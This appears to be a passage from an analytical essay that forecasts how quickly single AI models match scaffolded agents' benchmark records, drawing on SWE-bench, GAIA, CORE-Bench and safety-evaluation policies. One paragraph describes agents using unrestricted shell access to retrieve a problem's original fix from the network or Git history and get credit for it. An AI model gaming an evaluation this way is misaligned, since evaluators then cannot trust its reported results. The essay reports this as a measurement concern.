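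The best score that Martinez and Franch found on the leaderboard in September was 76.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 matched that score with mini-SWE-agent in the table that Guo and colleagues compiled, but got 76.4% in Vals AI's run. This difference of two problems out of 500 determines whether the lag ended in November 2025 with Opus 4.5 or in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 78.2%.

| Scaffolded record | Score | First match in mini-SWE-agent | Lag |
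|---|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases, January 2025 | 64.6% | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 4 months |
| Augment Code, March 2025 | 65.4% | Claude Opus 4, May, or GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 or 4 months |
| Best leaderboard entry by 18 September 2025 | 76.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025, or Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | At least 2 or at least 5 months |

The September lag has only a lower bound because the record may have been set some time before the count. It still shows the effect of the delay that AISI describes. Martinez and Franch report that the best results at the time came from Claude Sonnet 4, which was then almost four months old. If builders had found the same scaffold in May, it would have gone unmatched for at least six months. Slow scaffold development therefore shortens the measured lag, because the next model is already close to release when the record appears.

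In September, scaffolds also seemed to be contributing less than before. The best agent scored 76.8%, which was 11.9 points higher than Sonnet 4 in the minimal loop, a relative gain of 18%. That is less than half the gain in late 2024, though the benchmark also had less room left for improvement.

### What the benchmark's faults do to these lags

OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified's problems, while Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% were invalid. Faults that affect both sides of the comparison equally don't distort a lag measured well below the benchmark's ceiling. The four-month estimate is therefore fairly safe from such faults, since scores around 65% are far below the ceiling that either figure implies.

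Memorization is a more serious problem, because the January system and the May model came from different companies and may have memorized different amounts about the projects. After reading thousands of transcripts, Weights & Biases thought that o1 relied less than earlier models on prior knowledge of the projects. If Sonnet 4 relied on it more than o1 did, the match came too early. At the 2.7 points a month that Anthropic's models were gaining, each extra point from memorization would shorten the measured lag by about 11 days.

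The minimal loop may add to this error. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes in an appendix that agents in bash-only loops have unrestricted access to shell commands. A model that uses these commands to find the original fix through the network or Git history gets credit for solving the problem. A scaffold with a narrower set of tools might prevent this.

Tuning, by contrast, probably lengthened the lag. Weights & Biases ran 977 evaluations over about two months before reaching its score, and some of what it learned was probably specific to these problems, which would raise the threshold. Nobody has measured how large any of these effects were, so the four-month figure can't be reliably corrected.

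Lags that end in 2026 are much less reliable. By September, Claude Opus 5 had passed 485 problems (97.0%) in Vals AI's SWE-bench table. If about 82 problems are faulty, as OpenAI's review found, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of them. Even if only 5% are invalid, it passed at least ten. Some of those passes may have been good guesses, but a score that high must partly reflect something other than programming ability. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

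### Larger gaps on research tasks

Two studies outside software repair found larger differences between scaffolds. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. The scaffolds were a ReAct loop, a system that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a system that writes a full plan and then carries it out with a fresh prompt. Starace registered his predictions before collecting the data.

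He predicted that the leading models would depend less on the scaffold than weaker models would. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

| Model | Level 1 gap | Level 2 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
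| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap in the study, with 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. A statistical model of all the results also rejected the predicted direction.

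The table's 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 leaves out many runs in the structured scaffolds that were interrupted by a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out could make the structured scaffolds look better than they are if the fault occurred more often on hard questions, so the gap is better described as 14 to 28 points.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the two structured scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of tools and structure. For Opus 4.7, the two structured scaffolds improved on ReAct by almost the same amount, so the tools they shared could explain much of the improvement. With Gemini on the harder questions, the plan-first scaffold scored 86.0% and the planner-actor-rater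 scaffold scored 75.2%, which suggests that structure can matter too, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Starace planned to test the models with reasoning on, but switched it off for all of them to control costs. This is probably the study's biggest limitation for measuring a lag. A reasoning model can plan and check its work in its chain of thought, so turning reasoning off removes much of what a later single model would use to match a scaffold.

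Extra computation doesn't explain the structured scaffolds' lead. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 output tokens per attempt, while the others averaged 6 to 9 calls and about 3,000 tokens. After a tool error, ReAct still got the right answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% for the planner, actor and rater.

Nadgir and colleagues found an even larger gap on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The table shows scores on their corrected set of 39 tasks.

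| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own harness | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |

Reasoning settings differ between some of the cells, but GPT-5.4 used the same medium setting in CORE-Agent and Codex, and its scores still differ by 44 points. CORE-Agent, which was made for this benchmark, was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. If the threshold came from Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, putting GPT-5.4 into the same scaffold would not help it catch up.

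The transcripts suggest why. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 often tried to read its answer from an image of a chart, which it almost never did in Codex. Agents that turned to images after abandoning the paper's code were right about half the time, while agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it directly succeeded 95% of the time. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated.

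Adding subagents changed the score little here. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex without subagents, and between 92.3% and 97.4% when Codex could run up to one, three, six or nine subagents at once. With scores this close to the maximum, an improvement would be hard to detect.

### A lag measured in prices

Changing the scaffold may also make the same score cheaper to reach. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group, analyzes data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents. The data cover 18 models on benchmarks in software, science and web use. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper to reach.

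They put the fall in the price of a given level of performance at about a factor of 10 a year. The lag in price is then

L = log(price ratio) / log(yearly fall in price) = log 100 / log 10 = 2 years

Two years is an extreme case, because the baseline was a general-purpose scaffold in which the model writes Python code for every action, and a minimal loop might already have been much cheaper. In Vals AI's results for Opus 4.8, Claude Code cost about a third as much as mini-SWE-agent for a similar score. The formula gives Claude Code a price lag of about five and a half months, even though it had no lag in score.

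Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after accounting for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model. That result depends on which scaffolds and models are in the data. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, and many were specialised for it. The data also cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds' advantages are growing or shrinking.

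### Do scaffolds fade, or do new ones open new gaps?

One view is that each generation of models depends less on scaffolds than the last. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights. Results from the Center for AI Safety fit this view. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a command-line loop, while the later GPT-5.4 scored only 4 points higher.

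GPT-5.4 gained less from Codex than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and nano did, even after accounting for its having fewer failures to fix. Codex's gain was equivalent to 8% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed in Terminus-2, compared with 20% for mini and 23% for nano. Some of Codex's advantage may come from speed, as it did on Terminal-Bench, and a slow harness may hurt stronger models less.

The opposing view is that builders will keep finding scaffolds that let the newest models do more than they can alone. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to matter at least as much as they do now, though they present this only as a personal view. They also speculate that a company could gain an advantage over outsiders by training a model inside its own harness and adjusting the two together. Results from METR and Vals AI give that idea little support so far, since neither Claude Code nor Codex was more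 accurate than a simple loop. Guo and colleagues also expect harnesses to persist, with designers deciding how much of an agent's behaviour to train into the model rather than leave outside it.

Much of the disagreement disappears when results are compared on the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, scaffold gains appear to fade. The best scaffold's relative gain fell from almost 40% to 18% in under a year, and by 2026 two leading models scored higher in the minimal loop than in their developers' harnesses. But new tasks can produce new gaps between harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses differed by 37 points.

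Starace's results for Anthropic's models fit the same pattern. For the strongest model, the scaffold's effect nearly vanished on easy questions but stayed large on hard ones, as we would expect if scaffolds mainly help with tasks at the edge of a model's ability. GPT-5.5's gaps were small on both easy and hard questions, so this isn't a general rule.

The evidence that new scaffolds keep opening gaps is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. The 28-point gap on GAIA comes partly from different tools, and the 44-point gap on CORE-Bench comes from a scaffold that suited one model badly. Nadgir and colleagues ran five successive OpenAI models in Codex, but neither study ran successive versions of a model in a minimal loop, so neither gap can be converted into months. For software repair, where dated scores exist, single models took about two to five months to first reach a scaffolded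 record in 2025, and longer to pass it by a clear margin.

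## What do the lags imply for forecasting?

Those lags became known only after a single model had matched the scaffolded system. A forecaster usually needs an estimate sooner, on the day a scaffolded system sets a record and nobody knows which model will match it. One approach is to estimate how much extra training would have raised the score as much as the scaffold did, and then how long developers usually take to add that much training.

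### From a gain to a number of months

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the first quantity the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50% alone and 60% in a scaffold. If a model without the scaffold would need 5C to score 60%, the scaffold's gain is 5. The definition assumes that developers spend training compute efficiently, so that C is the least compute that would reach 50% without the scaffold.

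The team used published results rather than running experiments. It looked for cases in which a small model with an added technique beat a larger model without it, because each case gives a lower bound on the technique's gain. For example, GPT-3.5 outscored plain GPT-4 on the HumanEval programming problems when it used LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions and reflects on its failures. By common estimates, GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS is equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute.

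Most of the techniques in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The survey covers tools, prompts and training data as well as scaffolds. The table shows the techniques closest to scaffolding.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 on many benchmarks | up to 10 times |
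| LATS on HumanEval | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 mathematics solutions | more than 26 | 200 times |
| AlphaCode with 1,000 times as many samples | more than 100 | about 1,000 times |
| Tree of Thoughts, a search over reasoning steps | too little data | about 100 times |

Every gain in the table requires much more compute per answer, so a comparison at equal compute would show smaller gains. The measure is meaningless for many agents, because no multiple of C would let a bare model browse the web or run code.

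To turn a gain into months, let *effective compute* be training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and let it grow by a factor of g each year. After L months it has grown by g^(L/12). A single model should match the scaffold when that growth equals the gain, G, so

L = 12 · ln(G)/ln(g)

The formula is consistent with L ≈ Δ/s. If scores rise by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, that number appears in both Δ and s and cancels out.

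Estimates of g vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute grows about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models and that efficiency improves 2x to 6x a year, which together imply a g of 10 to 30. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 10 and calls that conservative. The efficiency term causes most of the disagreement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6x a year, or 9x among the most efficient models, with a range of 3x to 40x. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds only 2.1x.

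| Yearly growth, g | Assumption | 5x gain | 20x gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | training compute only | 12 months | 22 months |
| 8.6 | compute 4.1x, efficiency 2.1x | 9 months | 17 months |
| 10 | compute 5x, efficiency 2x | 8 months | 16 months |
| 15 | compute 5x, efficiency 3x | 7 months | 13 months |
| 30 | compute 5x, efficiency 6x | 6 months | 11 months |

A g of 5 now looks too low, because it leaves no room for better methods. With g between 10 and 30, a fivefold gain corresponds to six to eight months. These months count from when the model inside the scaffold was the best available. At g = 10, a tenfold gain implies a year, but GPT-4 already existed when researchers tested LATS with GPT-3.5, so part of that year had passed.

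### A test of the conversion

Google's Minerva model can be used as a check. It scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark by taking a vote among 64 answers. Davidson and colleagues fitted a trend to estimate the gain from Minerva's extra training, with and without the vote. The ratio of the two estimates isolates the effect of the vote.

| Benchmark | Training alone | Training and vote | Vote alone | Implied lag at g = 10 |
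|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 | 34 months |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 | about 36 | 19 months |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 5 | 12 | about 2.4 | 5 months |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 | about 1.2 | 1 month |

The observed lag on MATH was between 8.5 and 17 months. Even a 17-month lag would fit the formula only if effective compute had grown a hundredfold in a year. Davidson and colleagues describe some of these estimates as implausibly high and suspect that the trend they fitted doesn't hold over such a wide range. GPT-4 had also been trained on MATH's training problems, which made the match come sooner. The same vote on the same model is worth between one month and nearly three years, depending on the benchmark, so a gain measured on one benchmark is a poor guide to the lag on another.

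The conversion is even less reliable when progress comes from post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after the main training run. Developers can directly train a model to plan or check its work. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning in their survey typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. If such fine-tuning reproduces a scaffold worth 20x, the lag could be a few months, rather than the formula's estimate of about a year. o1-preview scored 11.6 points higher on MedQA than GPT-4o, which was released four months earlier. This gain was far above the earlier trend because OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason.

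The efficiency estimates also depend on what they measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* studies the main training run and attributes 88% of the efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute. Growth in efficiency then depends on which older model is the reference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* infers efficiency from how capable models are for their training compute, so its figure can include gains from post-training. That may explain part of the difference between 2.1x and 6x.

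These problems mostly make the formula's answer too long. But the published gains are often lower bounds, which makes the answer too short. Six to eight months is a reasonable first guess for a fivefold gain until someone measures the rate of progress on the benchmark itself.

### Forecasting two kinds of agent

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast scores for agents in a simple scaffold ("low elicitation") and in the best scaffolds available ("high elicitation"). The time between the dates at which the two forecasts reach a given score is a predicted lag, which can be tested directly.

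The method fits a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings by release date, then fits an S-shaped curve relating Elo to the benchmark score. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The team compared six methods on 38 older models, using early models to predict later ones. Going from date to Elo to score had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. Another method replaced Elo with a single number summarising each model's results on several benchmarks. Its error was slightly lower, at 8.2 points, but it needed scores that were missing for many leading models.

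For the low forecast, the team ran 17 models in its own scaffold, which had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in that scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. For the high forecast, the team added leaderboard results to its own data.

The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87%, though another passage in the paper gives 55% and 85%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is the natural model to compare them with. It scored 76.8% on the official leaderboard for the minimal loop, which Willison reproduces. Anthropic's self-reported score was 80.9%, according to Steel's list of published results.

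| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Best scaffold | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Gap | 33 points | 4 points | 29 points too wide |

The high forecast was within the method's usual error, and the low forecast missed by more than twice that error. The simple scaffold would have reached 77% in about January 2027 on the forecast's curve, 14 months after Opus 4.5 did. The remaining gap of 4 points has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the two results may not differ.

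Differences between the scaffolds explain some of the forecast's error. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each attempt after 50 messages or 2 million tokens and used no extra computation for reasoning, while Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% at a high reasoning setting. At a medium setting it scored 74.4%, still 20 points above the forecast. Their scaffold may also have been weak, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as the forecast, later scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent. Running Opus 4.5 in the original scaffold, whose code is public, would show how much the scaffold matters. Anthropic's 80.9% came from its own set-up, and Steel warns that such entries can differ in harness, time limits and permitted tools.

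Pimpale and colleagues had identified the most likely cause in advance. They fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before o1 and warned that models trained to reason could progress faster. Reasoning models plan and retry on their own, which helps a simple scaffold most. The narrower gap is consistent with AISI's finding that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds has shown signs of shrinking.

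The predicted lags were also wrong. The team expected the best scaffolds to reach 90% in March 2026 and the simple scaffold to reach it 22 months later, in January 2028. In Vals AI's SWE-bench table, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95.0% in the minimal loop. Anthropic had reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos that spring, so the actual lag at 90% was probably a few months. Scores that high partly reflect memorization and faulty tests, so this is weaker evidence than the January results.

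For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the same method gave dates only six months apart, December 2026 and June 2027. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because people had put far less effort into building Cybench agents. The predicted lag, whether six months or 22, may therefore depend more on how hard people have worked on a benchmark's scaffolds than on how fast models learn. The 95% interval for the earlier date spans three years, from April 2026 to April 2029, so it is much wider than the six-month difference.

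### Scaffolded scores as previews

If single models usually match a scaffold's score within a year, that score can be used to forecast how single models will perform next year. Single models could catch up because developers use records of agents at work to update both the model and the harness, as Guo and colleagues describe, or simply because models keep improving.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.2% in the best public scaffold was a good preview of what single models would soon reach. Claude Sonnet 4 passed that score in the minimal loop in May 2025, with 64.9%. The scaffolded result dates from the second half of 2024, so the lag was about 5 to 11 months. The low-elicitation curve doesn't reach 62% until May 2026, a year too late. A forecaster who instead expected single models to match the scaffold within a year would have been right.

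That is one case, and it is easy to pick in hindsight. Across the mathematics, puzzle and software records, the lags ran from 16 days to as much as 17 months, so a preview is a much better guide to the level that models will reach than to the date. It also indicates only the score, not how a model will reach it. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed Johan Land's multi-model system on ARC-AGI-2 too soon to have learned anything from it.

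Scaffolded scores are most useful as previews on new benchmarks, where there are too few single-model results to show a trend. A scaffolded score of 48% on a test where models alone score 19% at least shows that current models can produce those answers with some form of scaffolding. It doesn't support a forecast for a later single model if the scaffold had a tool or database that the later model won't have, or if the 48% counts problems solved in any of many attempts.

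### A margin for scaffolds built later

The lags also matter to safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities before release, because outsiders may build a better scaffold six months afterwards. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best techniques available, treating the result as a lower bound, and adding a *safety buffer*, so that protections start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. They cite as an example Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a threshold as met if it passed half the tasks.

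The buffer should depend on the score gap, because the lag can be very short even when the gap is large. Land's system led the best single model by almost 19 points, and a single model matched it 16 days later. An evaluator who dismissed scaffolds because the lag was only 16 days would have underestimated what people could already do with the older models. If later scaffolds could add 15 points and the dangerous level on some test is 60%, protections should start when a model alone scores 45%.

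The gap to use is also hard to choose. A buffer of 4 points, based on Opus 4.5 and SWE-bench Verified, would be much too small for an unfamiliar task like ARC-AGI-3, where changing the harness moved GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. A cautious evaluator would use the largest gap seen on comparable tasks.

Developers acknowledge the problem in their current policies but don't quantify it. The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets no numerical margin for later scaffolds. It does define one of its chemical and biological weapons thresholds by what a well-resourced team could accomplish using the model, which in principle includes any scaffold the team could build. An earlier edition had a separate section on capability assessment, while the current one relies on Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic also promises extra analyses between reports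 when it deploys a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Someone else's new scaffold for an existing model doesn't trigger an extra analysis, so it might be in use for months before the next report covers it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". AI Lab Watch's response, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that evaluations are supposed to establish an upper bound. The objection is fair, but an upper bound is very hard to get because developers replace their models every few months, so few people spend long enough on any one model to find its best scaffold.

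The lag helps estimate how long an old model in a new scaffold remains unusually capable, which is one part of the safety question. Once a newer single model can do the same things, the old combination adds less risk. This does not hold if the newer model has stricter safeguards, or if the older one's weights are public and nobody can withdraw them.

### Whether to build or wait

A company that needs better results can build a scaffold now or wait for a model that does as well alone. Let b be the months needed to build it, M the months from the start of the work until a single model matches it, v the net monthly benefit while it is ahead, and K the cost of building. The scaffold pays for itself if

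v(M − b) > K

Suppose a scaffold would solve an extra 100 tasks a month, worth $20 each, and add $500 a month in model fees, so v is $1,500 a month. If the scaffold takes two months and $8,000 of engineers' time to build, it breaks even when M is about 7.3 months. The company should therefore build it if a match is expected after ten months, but wait if one is expected after five.

Some scaffolds keep their lead much longer than others relative to the time spent building them. Weights & Biases spent about two months on its SWE-bench agent, which stayed ahead of single models in a minimal loop for four months. Ryan Greenblatt spent about six days on his ARC-AGI-1 scaffold, and no released single model matched it for ten months. The scaffolds most worth building are quick to make and target tasks that models handle badly, while the least worthwhile are long projects on benchmarks where models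 improve every few weeks.

The formula assumes that a scaffold is worthless once a model matches it, but the company could put the new model into the old scaffold. SWE-agent still added 7.5 points to Claude Sonnet 4, while OpenHands added only 0.8 points to Opus 4.5. A builder should therefore test the new model with and without the scaffold before counting on much benefit.

### Errors that distort a forecast

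A forecaster can easily count a scaffold's contribution twice by fitting a trend to a mix of single-model and scaffolded scores, then adding the scaffold's gain again. Suppose the best single model scores 50% today and gains 2 points a month, and scaffolds always add 10 points. In a year, the single model will score 74% and the scaffolded system 84%. If an analyst fits a line through today's single-model score of 50% and the scaffolded score of 72% in month six, the line rises by 3.7 points a month and reaches 94% after a year. Adding 10 points for scaffolds then gives 104%.

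This mistake is hard to notice in real data because the full SWE-bench leaderboard lists simple loops alongside systems that make several attempts and review them. For their high forecast, Pimpale and colleagues combined their own simple-scaffold scores with leaderboard scores, which may have made the curve too steep. Estimates of effective compute can contain the same mistake. If the 6x efficiency figure already includes post-training, a forecaster who multiplies g by another factor for post-training counts it twice.

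Forecasters also tend to learn only from scaffolds that single models have matched. Leaving out censored lags, which have not yet ended, makes the average lag too short. Examples are the lags for GPT-6 Astra's adapter score on ARC-AGI-3 and GenCluster's olympiad score. Scaffolds that never beat a plain model had no lag to measure, and they are also missing from the record because nobody announces them.

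Faster model progress can also look like faster absorption. If the scaffold's gain stays at 5x, the formula gives a lag of 12 months when g is 5 and just under 6 months when g is 30.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a scaffolded agent scores 70% on a new software benchmark of 500 tasks, while the best single model scores 55% in the minimal loop. The scaffold uses more tokens, and rerunning the single model with the same token budget raises its score to 58%. That leaves a gap of 12 points to close.

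Single models have gained about 2 points a month on similar tasks, so the 12-point gap implies a lag of six months. A rate of 1 to 3 points a month would put the lag between 4 and 12 months. As a check, if scores rise 20 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, 12 points correspond to a gain of about 4x. That gain takes five to seven months when effective compute grows by a factor g of 10 to 30 a year. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both calculations start from the same 12-point gap.

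The forecast range should be wider than 4 to 12 months. New models arrive in jumps, so one good release could close the gap in a few weeks, while an unlucky release schedule could add a few months. Past software records took about two to five months to match, but some records in other areas took more than a year or remain unmatched. A reasonable forecast is a median of 6 months, with a 10% chance of a match within 2.4 months and a 10% chance of none within 15. These percentages are a judgement because there are too few data to calculate them.

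| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A single model first reaches 70% | median 6 months; 80% range 2.4 to 15 months |
| A single model leads by a statistically clear margin | median about 9 months |
| Best scaffolded score at month 6 | 70% or higher, depending on what scaffolds add to the new models |

The second row is later because a clear lead on 500 tasks requires a margin of nearly 6 points, or about three more months of progress. The last row has no upper figure because adding the earlier 12-point gain from the scaffold to the new model's 70% would assume that the scaffold helps the new model as much as it helped its predecessor.

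If six months pass without a match, the forecaster should move the predicted date later. Under a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve that fits the median and range above, half of the remaining probability lies beyond 9.7 months, so the new median is almost four months away even though the original forecast date has passed.
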